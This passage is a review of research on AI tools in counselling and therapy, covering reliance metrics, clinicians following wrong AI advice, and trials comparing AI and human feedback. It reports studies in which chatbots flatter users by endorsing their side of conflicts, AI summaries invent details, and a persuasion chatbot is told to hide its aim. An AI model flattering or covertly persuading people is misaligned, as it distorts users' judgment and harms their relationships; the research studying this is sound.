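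The students' written revisions are more informative about how they responded to the AI's suggestions. In 17 cases, a student compared her reply with the AI's and then decided what she would say now. Students combined the two replies in ten cases, copied the AI's version in five and kept their own in two. Without AI feedback, students revised five of ten replies.

Louie and colleagues take the hybrids as a sign that students engaged critically with the AI. That seems fair, but part of the rise in revisions, from 50% to 88%, may come from the instructions. Students without AI feedback had to say whether they would keep or change their reply, while those with it had to write out how they would respond now, which invites a new answer. The counts also don't measure whether the AI's version was better, so we can't tell from them whether students who copied it were being lazy or using good judgment.

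Despite the rating of 5.90, 17 of the 25 students ticked unhelpful AI feedback as a concern at the end of the course, and 15 wanted its criteria to vary more from week to week. One found the feedback "repetitive and narrowly focused", and said it often failed to offer alternatives when they tried new techniques. Thirteen wanted feedback on how they sounded, which the software couldn't give because it read only the transcript.

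### Suggestions while answering a client

CAIA, a German system for counselling by email, comments on the client's messages instead of grading the counsellor. It summarises what the client has written, draws a diagram of the people in their life, offers hypotheses about those relationships and suggests what the counsellor could do next. Counsellors write every reply themselves and can open or ignore each panel. In *CAIA in Practice* (Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues, 2026), 34 counsellors used it for four weeks in 36 email exchanges, and it produced 1,257 outputs.

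The researchers recorded which panels 31 of the counsellors opened, and sorted 58 comments that counsellors left in a notes panel:

| Function | Share of panel openings | Positive comments | Negative comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested next steps | 16.8% | 8 | 5 |
| Hypotheses | 15.8% | 3 | 7 |
| Summary of the exchange | 15.0% | 5 | 1 |
| What the client wants | 13.1% | 5 | 4 |
| Client's current situation | 12.7% | 3 | 2 |
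| Diagram of relationships | 11.7% | 1 | 14 |

The remaining openings were of two ordinary tools for notes and highlighting. With eight panels, equal use would give each 12.5%, so counsellors did prefer suggestions and hypotheses, but only modestly. The preference was clearer when they were writing, as they had the suggestions or hypotheses panel open in about 26% of writing sessions, compared with about 18% for all the summaries and the diagram together. However, counsellors may not have been reading the panels they had open.

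Counsellors opened the hypotheses often but criticised them more than they praised them, calling some "superficial". Steigerwald and colleagues argue that a hypothesis that a counsellor disagrees with can be valuable, because working out why she disagrees makes her think harder about the case. Counsellors often moved between the hypotheses and the facts about the client's situation, as if testing one against the other. But the researchers had asked them to explore the tools and write down feedback, so they may have done some of this only because they were asked to.

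Errors did the most damage to the relationship diagram, which gave people the wrong roles and showed the same institution twice. Counsellors used it less as exchanges went on, although they may also have needed it less once they knew who was who. The diagram received 14 of the 33 negative comments. Without it, positive comments would have outnumbered negative ones by 24 to 19.

Counsellors also complained about errors in the summaries, where the AI had added information that wasn't in the messages and left out important points. Steigerwald and colleagues conclude that such errors quickly undermine trust. The counsellors' comments support this, but the study didn't track trust with a questionnaire, so it can't show how far trust fell or whether it recovered.

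Counsellors may also have complained most about the errors that were easiest to find. The client's email is on the same screen as the diagram, so a counsellor can easily see when the diagram labels an uncle as a brother. A hypothesis that a teenager's drinking distracts her parents from their own conflict is much harder to check, and a counsellor could find it stimulating for weeks before discovering that it was wrong. A lack of complaints about such a hypothesis is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than a lack of complaints about a diagram.

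Thirteen trained students played the clients from written case descriptions, each writing to two or three counsellors. This protected real clients from errors, but it also made it safer for counsellors to try out the AI's ideas. With real clients, counsellors might check its suggestions more carefully or have no time to open the panels. The students had also agreed to take part in a test of an AI system, whereas many of the clients in Malins and colleagues' study chose to keep the software out of their sessions.

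## Do people who report trust also rely on the system?

People's opinions of a system can differ from how they use it, and the difference matters most when the system's advice is wrong. Counsellors using CAIA often opened its hypotheses even though they criticised them more than they praised them. People with a low opinion of AI tend to accept less of its advice, but trust ratings don't measure whether someone accepts good suggestions and rejects bad ones. Clinicians in two experiments often followed wrong advice, or did worse because of it, even though they rated it slightly lower.

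### Trust as a guide to reliance

The usual definition of trust as an attitude comes from Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance*. In their account, people's beliefs about a system shape their trust in it, trust shapes what they intend to do, and reliance is the action they then take if circumstances allow.

Trust therefore guides reliance but doesn't determine it. A therapist might trust a tool that summarises her clients' emails but never open it because she has five minutes between sessions. Her colleague might distrust it but paste in its summary anyway because he is behind with his paperwork. Lee and See also mention workload and people's confidence in their own ability, which can change how much people rely on a system even if their trust stays the same.

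Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named the two ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting it when it could help. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits.

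Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that they often occur because designers forget how rare the danger is. Suppose software screens 1,000 messages, ten of which come from people at risk of suicide. It flags nine of the ten, but also 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Only nine of its about 59 alarms are real, so a counsellor may learn to ignore all of them, including the real ones.

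To avoid both errors, people should match their trust to how well the system performs, which Lee and See call calibration. Trusting it beyond its abilities (overtrust) leads to misuse, and trusting it too little (distrust) leads to disuse. Trust should also change enough when performance changes, and it should be specific to the task. The man with panic attacks would be well calibrated if he trusted the chatbot to help him word an email to his landlord but not to advise him about trains. A single overall trust score would average his trust in the chatbot for these two tasks.

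Questionnaires can't easily show whether users' trust matches a system's performance, because the two have no common unit. Nobody can say whether an average trust rating of 5 out of 7 is too high for software that is right 80% of the time. Researchers can more easily check whether trust falls when the software gets worse.

People who are more trusting of automation are sometimes better at noticing its failures. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. The reason is unclear, but they suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

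### Counting what people do

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of decisions in which a person ends up agreeing with the AI. The switch rate is the share in which a person changes their first decision after seeing the AI's advice. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right.

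When the decision is a number, researchers can also calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

Suppose a therapist expects a client's depression score to fall by 4 points in the next month. Software predicts a fall of 10, and she revises her estimate to 7. Her weight of advice is (7 − 4) / (10 − 4) = 0.5, meaning she moved halfway toward the software's prediction. Ignoring the advice would give 0 and adopting it fully would give 1. The formula is undefined if her first estimate equals the software's. A high value isn't necessarily good, because if the score then fell by 4 points, she would have been more accurate ignoring the software.

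Over-reliance is the share of unsound suggestions that a person accepts, and under-reliance is the share of sound suggestions that they reject.

Suppose a clinician sees 100 suggestions, 80 sound and 20 unsound. She accepts 76 of the sound ones and 14 of the unsound ones, so her acceptance rate is 90%. She rejects 4 of the 80 sound suggestions, so her under-reliance is 5%. But she accepts 14 of the 20 unsound ones, so her over-reliance is 70%.

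Her acceptance rate doesn't reveal that last figure, because other clinicians could reach 90% in different ways:

| Clinician | Sound accepted (of 80) | Unsound accepted (of 20) | Acceptance | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician above | 76 | 14 | 90% | 5% | 70% |
| A better judge | 80 | 10 | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| A worse judge | 70 | 20 | 90% | 12.5% | 100% |

In general, if a share p of the suggestions is sound,

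acceptance = p × (1 − under-reliance) + (1 − p) × over-reliance.

With only the acceptance rate and p, there is one equation and two unknowns. Here, over-reliance could be anything from 50% to 100%.

A trust score doesn't help here, because all three clinicians might reasonably mark 6 out of 7 for "I can trust the system" when four in five suggestions were sound. The first clinician might consider herself careful because she rejected ten suggestions. Yet she handled 82 of the 100 correctly, accepting 76 sound suggestions and rejecting 6 unsound ones, which is only two more than if she had accepted everything.

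Even the 70% doesn't show how often the AI misled her, because she might have made the same mistake on her own in, say, nine of the 14 cases. To find out, researchers have people decide first, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and it was wrong. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this two-step design, although people who have already committed to an answer may treat advice differently from people who see it before deciding.

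To use these measures, someone has to decide which suggestions are sound. That is easy when an X-ray either shows a fracture or doesn't, but a client's message has many good replies, and experts may disagree about which replies are bad. CAIA's usage logs and the counts of students who copied CARE's replies record behaviour, but researchers can't calculate either rate from them without a verdict on each suggestion. Raees and Papangelis note that most existing measures come from tasks with one correct answer, and that researchers have hardly explored which measures to use for generative AI.

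### When clinicians get wrong advice

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested this in mental health before ChatGPT existed. The researchers asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Some cases came with a recommendation that the researchers had written but presented as the output of a machine-learning model. They made one in three of these recommendations wrong. Five experts had scored each drug for each patient as 0 (a poor choice), 0.5 or 1 (the best).

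Clinicians scored an average of 0.357 without a recommendation, 0.384 with a correct one and 0.299 with a wrong one. The gain from correct advice could be due to chance, but the loss from wrong advice probably wasn't. Even so, they rated correct and wrong recommendations almost equally helpful, at 3.52 and 3.40 out of 5. Explanations didn't protect them from wrong advice, and scores were lowest, at 0.262, when a wrong recommendation came with a list of the features in the patient's history that had supposedly led to it.

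Clinicians who said they were more familiar with machine learning tended to find the recommendations more helpful (correlation of 0.32). But those who said they were "extremely familiar" chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar at all. At face value, clinicians who found the recommendations more helpful were less likely to follow them.

Another explanation is that some participants may have marked high numbers on every scale and clicked on any drug, since Jacobs and colleagues recruited through social media and paid $20. Picking at random from the 24 drugs that the experts scored would match the recommendation about 4% of the time. The clinicians who claimed more familiarity also chose worse drugs and were more confident in their choices, which fits this explanation.

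In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of autism referrals, 21 doctors and trainees each read four children's records, two with software that highlighted relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. They made the right decision 62.5% of the time when the software's suggestion was correct and 40% of the time when it was wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees made the wrong decision all four times, while fully trained doctors made the right decision four times out of six.

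These percentages are very rough because they come from only ten decisions in which the software was wrong, but the ratings are still a useful warning. Of the 21 participants, 19 agreed that most people would learn to use the software very quickly, and participants were about as confident in their decisions when it was wrong as when it was right. Usability ratings alone would give a hospital no reason to worry about its trainees.

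Much of the other evidence comes from general medicine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, illustrates the danger with a trial in which physicians used a language model. It also describes the error of failing to act because the AI didn't prompt it. If a tool never suggests asking a client about suicide and her counsellor never asks, acceptance rates miss the error because there was no suggestion to accept or reject.

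Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, measured both trust in and acceptance of the same recommendations. They gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases each, ten with correct recommendations and 11 with wrong ones. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated it from 1 to 7 on trust, transparency and how likely they were to act on it, and then learned whether it was correct.

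Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, by about 0.8 points after adjustment, but still accepted 374 of 748 (50%). They accepted 84% of the correct ones, and the remaining 16% includes some cases in which they ran out of time. Acceptance therefore fell along with trust, but someone who saw only the trust ratings might wrongly conclude that participants had spotted the errors.

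The study didn't test whether a person who trusted a particular recommendation less was more likely to reject it. Participants also decided first, then rated their trust on the same screen, so some may have adjusted their ratings to justify what they had just done. Their general trust in AI, rated beforehand, was not clearly related to their trust in individual recommendations. So a clinic that surveyed its staff's trust in AI before buying a tool might learn little about how they would judge its advice.

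Reliance varies widely between settings. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model. When they were wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 64% of the time. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists switched in only 10% of such cases, but they kept their own correct answer 86% of the time when the AI was wrong.

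The 46 physicians were more likely to follow the model's advice, whether correct or wrong, when they judged that at least one of its sources supported the answer. They adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without such a source, but resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92%. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so those who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources generously.

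Only some researchers have directly compared people's attitudes with their behaviour. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses, whether or not they liked AI or thought it reliable. The researchers had expected physicians with favourable attitudes to give more. The study could have missed a small effect of attitude.

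*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that people with negative attitudes towards AI were less likely to agree with its recommendations. A sceptic may accept less advice overall but still accept a wrong suggestion that looks plausible, and may also reject more good ones. Eleven of the studies in the review measured attitudes beforehand, but none tested whether those attitudes affected how well people performed.

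### Warnings that change ratings

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning that lowers people's trust also makes them harder to mislead. The 2,610 participants had each been in a conflict with someone, for instance over excluding a person. They discussed it with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. AI that flatters and agrees with people in this way is called sycophantic.

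Some participants saw no label above the chat, and some saw one stating only that the chatbot was AI, which had no detectable effect on anything. Others read that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. A fourth group read the same warning and a statement that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being. These are the effects of the two stronger labels, in standard deviations, compared with no label:

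| Rating | Flattery warning | Warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in its morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair the relationship | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Only the changes in the first four rows were statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change how people see a flattering AI without reducing its influence. They suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, feelings that the labels did not change.

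The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because the flattery warning's two effects were nearly the same size. Its effect on trust in performance was −0.11 and only just significant (p = 0.049), and its effect on people's belief that they were right was −0.08 and not significant (p = 0.15). The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be worth having. Their confidence intervals rule out a benefit that large for only one of the four results in the last two rows, the effect of the longer warning on repairing the relationship. The labels may have reduced the chatbot's influence slightly, but not reliably.

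The last two rows are also self-reports, collected straight after the chat, and nobody checked who actually apologised. Still, the experiment shows that a drop in trust ratings isn't good evidence that a warning has protected anyone.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) measured a chatbot's influence by asking 1,500 British adults for their opinions before and after a conversation in which it argued for a policy. The chatbot moved support by an average of 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying it as AI. The label made no meaningful difference to how warm or manipulative people found the chatbot either.

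One reason is that 98 to 99% of participants knew they were talking to an AI even without the label. In many of the authenticity experiments, by contrast, the label determined whether readers thought a human had written the reply, so it could make more of a difference.

Another group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would argue for and that it was meant to hide its aim. This cut the shift to 6.3 points. These participants also found the chatbot colder and more manipulative, so both its ratings and its influence fell in this group. Telling people a chatbot's aim may be more useful than the label alone, but the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing the aim from that of the other details in the instructions.

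Neither of these is a counselling study. A political argument is very different from a conversation about panic attacks, and even the people who discussed real conflicts did so as part of a paid survey, not because they were seeking help.

### Emotional dependence

None of the measures of reliance would detect emotional dependence. A woman who can't sleep without an hour of chatbot conversation but ignores all its suggestions would have an over-reliance score of 0%. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a paper on people who turn to AI in a mental-health crisis, suggests that over-reliance in this setting may look more like psychological dependency than misplaced trust. It distinguishes AI that serves as a bridge to human support from AI that replaces human contact altogether, and calls for validated measures of dependence. It also notes that human-run crisis lines face a similar problem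 with very frequent callers.

Time spent with a chatbot is a poor measure of dependence. Two people might each talk to one for an hour a night, one while waiting for a therapy appointment and the other after she has stopped answering her friends' calls. To tell them apart, a questionnaire has to ask about distress when the chatbot is unavailable, failed attempts to cut down, and lost contact with other people. Researchers also use the word "dependence" for something much milder. Ibrahim and colleagues write that warning labels reduced dependence on flattering AI, but they measured how likely people said they were to use it again for similar questions.

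People who trusted ChatGPT more tended to become more emotionally dependent on it in a four-week experiment by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to type or speak to ChatGPT, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Across all groups, people who used it more each day tended to report more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with others.

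The researchers did not randomly assign how much people used or trusted the chatbot, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, loneliness may have led people to use it more, or both may have happened in the same person. Some evidence suggests that a chatbot's manner can make other people less appealing. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations with flattering AI lowered people's satisfaction with their real-world social interactions.

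High trust and frequent use are therefore ambiguous measures of success. A developer would normally count both as success, and may well be right about a person who practises a breathing exercise every evening. But someone becoming dependent could give the same answers, and her trust score and session count would rise as her situation got worse. A clinician whose client talks to a chatbot every night could ask the client what happens on nights when she can't, and whom else she has talked to that week.

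## Do good ratings mean that the support works?

Ratings, good or poor, are weak evidence of whether AI support works. Researchers also have to measure symptoms, skills or safety, and few have measured these alongside ratings in the same study. In a Swedish trial, patients expected less from AI feedback than from a therapist's, but the trial detected no difference in how much the two helped. In another experiment, people preferred a flattering chatbot that left them less willing to make up after a quarrel.

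### What patients expect

Credibility is how convincing a treatment seems, and expectancy is how much improvement a person expects from it. Researchers usually measure both with the six-item Credibility/Expectancy Questionnaire, which Grant Devilly and Thomas Borkovec published in 2000. Its items include how logical the treatment seems and how much people think their symptoms will improve. People can fill it in before treatment starts.

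What patients expect from a treatment may influence how well it works. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) cites an earlier trial in which patients with social anxiety took the antidepressant escitalopram. Those who thought it was an active placebo, a pill that has side effects but doesn't treat the condition, responded less than a third as often as those who knew what they were taking. If beliefs about a drug can reduce its effect that much, telling patients that AI wrote their feedback might make therapy less effective too.

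Hlynsson and colleagues recruited people with social anxiety disorder, a strong fear of situations in which others might judge them. At screening, 349 people rated an online course twice, once imagining that a therapist would comment on their exercises and once imagining that an AI would. The average rating was 35.0 points with a therapist and 30.0 with an AI. About 74% found the therapist version more credible, 14% preferred the AI version on this measure, and 12% rated the two equally.

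The paper reports a standardised difference of 0.72, which is not comparable with most values of d in this field. It is the 5-point difference divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people, about 7 points. Dividing by the standard deviation of the ratings, about 10.3, gives 0.48. Most people's ratings differed in the same direction, but not by much. Of the 263 people who entered the trial, 49% said they would choose feedback from a human, 13% would choose AI and 37% had no preference.

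### Six groups

The course lasted nine weeks and included exercises in which patients faced situations they feared. Hlynsson and colleagues randomly assigned patients to six groups. Four received weekly written feedback, with its actual source crossed with its stated source, as in the best experiments on authenticity. At the end, patients in these four groups rated who they thought had written it, from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human):

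| Who wrote the feedback | What patients heard | Patients | Average belief at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 45 | 58.3 |
| Human | AI | 43 | 30.4 |
| AI | Human | 44 | 34.8 |
| AI | AI | 44 | 22.3 |
| Nobody (self-help) | – | 44 | – |
| Nobody (waitlist, course later) | – | 43 | – |

OpenAI's models drafted the AI feedback, and a licensed psychologist read every message before patients received it. The psychologist changed none of them, so patients read unedited AI text, but with a safeguard that an ordinary chatbot lacks. Thirteen therapists wrote the human feedback. Ten of them were students in their final semester of clinical training, so the study mostly compared AI with trainees.

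The main outcome was the score on the Social Phobia Inventory, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 68. Patients started at about 40, and the waitlist group was still at 40 after nine weeks. The five groups that took the course ended 13.6 points lower than the waitlist group (d = 1.23), a large and fairly precise effect.

Patients with AI feedback ended 1.15 points higher, meaning slightly worse, than those with human feedback. Patients told that an AI wrote their feedback ended 0.73 points lower than those told that a human did. Either difference could easily be due to chance. Neither the actual nor the stated source had a detectable effect on working alliance, and the actual source had none on depression or general anxiety. The trial therefore found no clear sign that the lower credibility of AI feedback affected the results. Afterward, only about 20% of participants wanted to know who had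 really written their feedback.

### Was the AI feedback as good as the therapists'?

The trial by Hlynsson and colleagues can't establish that AI feedback works about as well as the treatment it was compared with. They ran a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new treatment is at worst only slightly less effective than the old one. They set the largest acceptable disadvantage at 0.30 standard deviations, or 3.32 points, so AI feedback would pass if the whole 95% confidence interval for its disadvantage lay below 3.32. The interval ran from −3.62 to 5.91, which means AI feedback could plausibly have been better by more than 3 points or worse by almost 6.

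The trial was too small to pass this test without luck. The interval extends about 4.8 points either side of the estimate, so its upper limit would have exceeded 3.32 even if the two kinds of feedback had come out exactly level. To pass, AI feedback would have had to do about 1.4 points better than the therapists'. Enrolment stopped at 263 of a planned 480 people. Because intervals shrink with the square root of the sample size, the full trial would have had a margin of error of roughly

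4.8 × √(263 / 480) = 3.5 points,

which is still slightly too wide for an exact tie to pass, assuming that as many people had dropped out.

A second analysis, which is easier to use for a decision, gave a 79% probability that the two differ by less than 3.32 points, a 17% probability that AI feedback is worse by more than that, and a 4% probability that it is better by more than that. A clinic with no therapists to spare might be more willing to accept those odds than one that has enough.

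Dropout adds to the doubt, because only 96 of the 176 patients who were due to get feedback completed the final questionnaire. Among them, the estimated disadvantage of AI feedback was 3.12 points, just inside the margin. The main estimate of 1.15 points also uses the weekly scores of people who later left, and it is accurate only if those scores are a fair guide to how they would have ended up. It is mildly reassuring that 48 of 88 patients remained under each kind of feedback.

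The result about labels is also weak, because patients only partly believed the labels. Those who got AI feedback labelled as human rated their belief that a human wrote it at an average of 34.8 out of 100, so they leaned towards thinking an AI had written it. Overall, the human label raised belief in a human writer by 20 points. Patients had agreed in advance that the researchers might mislead them, which probably made them suspicious. They also rated their belief only once, after treatment, when those who had improved may have been more likely to think a human had written the feedback. People in ordinary treatment have no reason to expect deception, so an honest label might affect them more.

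The four groups that received written feedback ended 0.96 points higher than the self-help group, with an interval from −4.69 to 6.60. If written feedback adds nothing to this course, AI and human feedback would do equally well because neither has an effect. Feedback may still help, since only 20 of the 44 self-help patients completed the final questionnaire and the interval includes a modest benefit. But until a trial shows that a therapist's feedback works better than none, matching it is only weak evidence that AI feedback helps.

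Hlynsson and colleagues suggest that the barrier to AI-supported therapy may be expectations rather than outcomes. They could test this more directly by checking whether the patients who found AI feedback least credible improved least when they received it. Comparing averages can't settle this, partly because the most sceptical people may be missing from the results. Of the 349 people who rated credibility, 86 never entered the trial, and many others left before the end. The researchers registered the trial only in April 2026, the month screening ended, and Carlbring has received honoraria from OpenAI.

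The trial does support the narrower conclusion that patients' initial doubts about AI feedback are not a good enough reason for a clinic to reject it. Patients with such doubts can still do well on a course that includes it.

### Does a good alliance come before improvement?

Ratings of the working alliance did predict later symptoms in this trial. Patients who received feedback rated their alliance every week on a six-item questionnaire, and Hlynsson and colleagues averaged the ratings within each of three phases. After accounting for earlier symptoms, each additional point of alliance was associated with symptoms 0.11 points lower in the next phase (p = 0.037). Symptoms did not clearly predict later alliance (p = 0.26).

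The order is evidence against the simplest explanation, that people like their helper because they already feel better. But the effect is small. A patient who rated the alliance 10 points higher than another would be expected to score about 1 point lower on the 68-point symptom scale. The analysis was exploratory and included 86 patients, and the researchers say the result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests they ran.

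It also compares different patients. A conscientious patient might rate the alliance highly and also do all the exercises, and the improvement might come from the exercises. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that a patient improves more after weeks in which their own alliance rating rises. Hlynsson and colleagues tried to fit a model that would test this but had too little data.

### Satisfied with or without AI

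Satisfaction ratings may not have reflected a real benefit in a trial by Sadeh-Sharvit, Del Camp and colleagues (2023), *Effects of an Artificial Intelligence Platform for Behavioral Interventions*. The platform, made by Eleos Health, transcribes therapy sessions, gives therapists feedback on their techniques and drafts their notes. At an American clinic, 23 patients had therapists who used it and 24 had therapists who did not. Depression scores fell by 34% with the platform and 20% without it, while anxiety scores fell by 29% with it and 8% without. The researchers called these outcomes superior. Patients' satisfaction was almost identical, at 4.50 out of 5 with the platform and 4.43 without it.

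The symptom results are weaker than the percentages suggest. The percentages describe changes within each group, and those changes did not differ significantly between the groups. After two months, average depression scores were 6.0 with the platform and 6.7 without it, on a scale that goes up to 27. Only 16 patients in each group provided symptom data. Therapists also chose which group to join, so those who used the platform may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. The research team included staff of Eleos Health.

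Attendance differed more clearly. Patients whose therapists used the platform came to 5.2 sessions on average, compared with 3.1 for the others. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, but keener therapists could. Satisfaction ratings didn't reflect the gap either, but both averages were close to the maximum of 5, which left little room for a difference. The published averages, standard deviations and test statistics are also all consistent with ratings from only eight patients in one group and seven in the other, which would be too few to show whether satisfaction tracks benefit.

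*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) provides much stronger evidence that feeling helped and being helped can differ. The researchers had 2,302 British adults talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. They randomly assigned most of them to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group to discuss hobbies. Two to three weeks later, participants said whether they had followed the chatbot's advice and whether doing so had made them feel better.

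About 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, and they rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not. In the hobby group, 60% had followed a suggestion, and they also rated the benefit about one point higher than those who hadn't. The higher ratings therefore don't prove that the advice about problems worked. Perhaps people feel good after doing anything they have resolved to do, or people who act on suggestions are more inclined to report improvement.

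Results from the well-being questionnaires were similar. People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who discussed hobbies, but the groups did not detectably differ by the follow-up. In every group, about 6 to 8% of participants had become noticeably more depressed or anxious by then. Without the hobby group for comparison, readers could have attributed these declines, or any improvements, to the chatbot's advice. Most participants were not in distress, and each had a single conversation, so weeks of support for someone with depression might have a larger effect, whether good or bad.

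Ratings of an adviser can also fail to predict its influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or had no discussion. They judged the chatbots more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups.

### Warmth without technique

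A chatbot can be good at the parts of therapy that users notice and worse at the parts that are supposed to produce change. In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Arthur Herbener of Aarhus University and colleagues gave 65 students with mild to moderate distress one session each of cognitive behavioural therapy with a chatbot, typically for problems such as perfectionism or fear of giving presentations. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a second model monitored each 30-minute conversation and prompted the chatbot when it was time to move from getting acquainted to working out the problem and trying a technique.

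Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which runs from 0 to 66. A score of 40 counts as competent, and 30 of the 65 sessions reached it. The chatbot's adjusted average was 38.1. Human therapists averaged 40.3 in the earlier studies that Herbener and colleagues pooled for comparison (d = −0.30). Against only the six most rigorous of those studies, the chatbot's disadvantage was smaller and not statistically significant (d = −0.08).

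Within that total, the chatbot did better than human therapists on general skills such as expressing warmth and understanding. It did worse on the skills specific to this therapy, including identifying a client's key beliefs, leading her to discover things for herself and adapting the method to her. For example, a student might dread presentations because she thinks one stumble will make everyone despise her. The chatbot might respond kindly to her fear but never find that belief or help her test it.

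Both sets of scores came from the raters, so the study doesn't show that users overlooked poor technique because they liked the chatbot. But users' own ratings elsewhere are compatible with that worry. People who talked to Amanda rated it highly for not making them feel judged, and lower for exploring the issue in depth. A rating form that covered only warmth would have made Herbener's chatbot look better than a therapist.

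The comparison with humans is indirect. The therapists had treated different people, whose problems may have been more severe, and the scale was designed for recordings in which raters can hear a voice. Raters also knew that they were scoring an AI. Herbener told Dolan that skill an observer can see is not the same as clinical effectiveness. High ratings may not mean better skill either, since in the trial of the training tool CARE, the activity students rated most highly brought no measured improvement in their next practice.

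### Do users notice bad advice?

Users sometimes prefer flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real past conflict with a chatbot. Unlike the experiment on warning labels, this one gave only half the participants a flattering chatbot, which endorsed their behaviour. The other half got one that did not. The journal *Science* published the research in March 2026, according to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026).

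After eight rounds of conversation, people with the flattering chatbot felt about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those with the other chatbot, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that chose between the two chatbots by user ratings would therefore pick the one with the worse outcomes.

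That verdict depends on apologising being the better course. Cheng and colleagues chose conflicts similar to ones where online readers had judged the writer at fault, but some participants may have been right to stand firm. Participants also reported what they intended to do, not what they did.

People may miss such flattery even when they are looking for it. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer Reddit posts from people venting or seeking advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The researchers studied endorsement, which means agreeing with the poster's interpretation of events or condemnation of someone else. For example, if a woman writes that her sister ignored her call out of spite, a reply can comfort her by saying that this must hurt without endorsing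 her view that it was spite.

Two raters with clinical training marked endorsement in a sample of the replies, and 94 members of the public rated the replies on a simplified version of the same form. By majority vote, the public identified 18 of the 30 instances that both trained raters had marked, or 60% (95% interval 42 to 75%), and seldom saw endorsement where there was none. They rated the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4), although across the full set of replies the friend endorsed more and offered fewer alternative interpretations.

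The equal ratings are less damning than they look, because the friend's replies scored only about 0.3 standard deviations higher for endorsement. The experts also had trouble judging endorsement. Their agreement was 0.40, compared with 0.80 for comfort, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Endorsement isn't always a mistake, either, since the sister may well have been spiteful. The public were reading strangers' posts. The writers would know more about the facts, but would probably also find it harder to object to a reply that took their side.

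Results were similar for practical safety advice. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), participants rated chatbots' answers about problems such as a partner secretly tracking someone's phone. They rated how confident they would be in following the answers and how difficult that would be. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and those that experts thought fell short. Participants weren't approving everything, since they rated one of the four chatbots clearly lower than the others. But only 22 answers counted as perfect, which makes a modest difference easy to miss.

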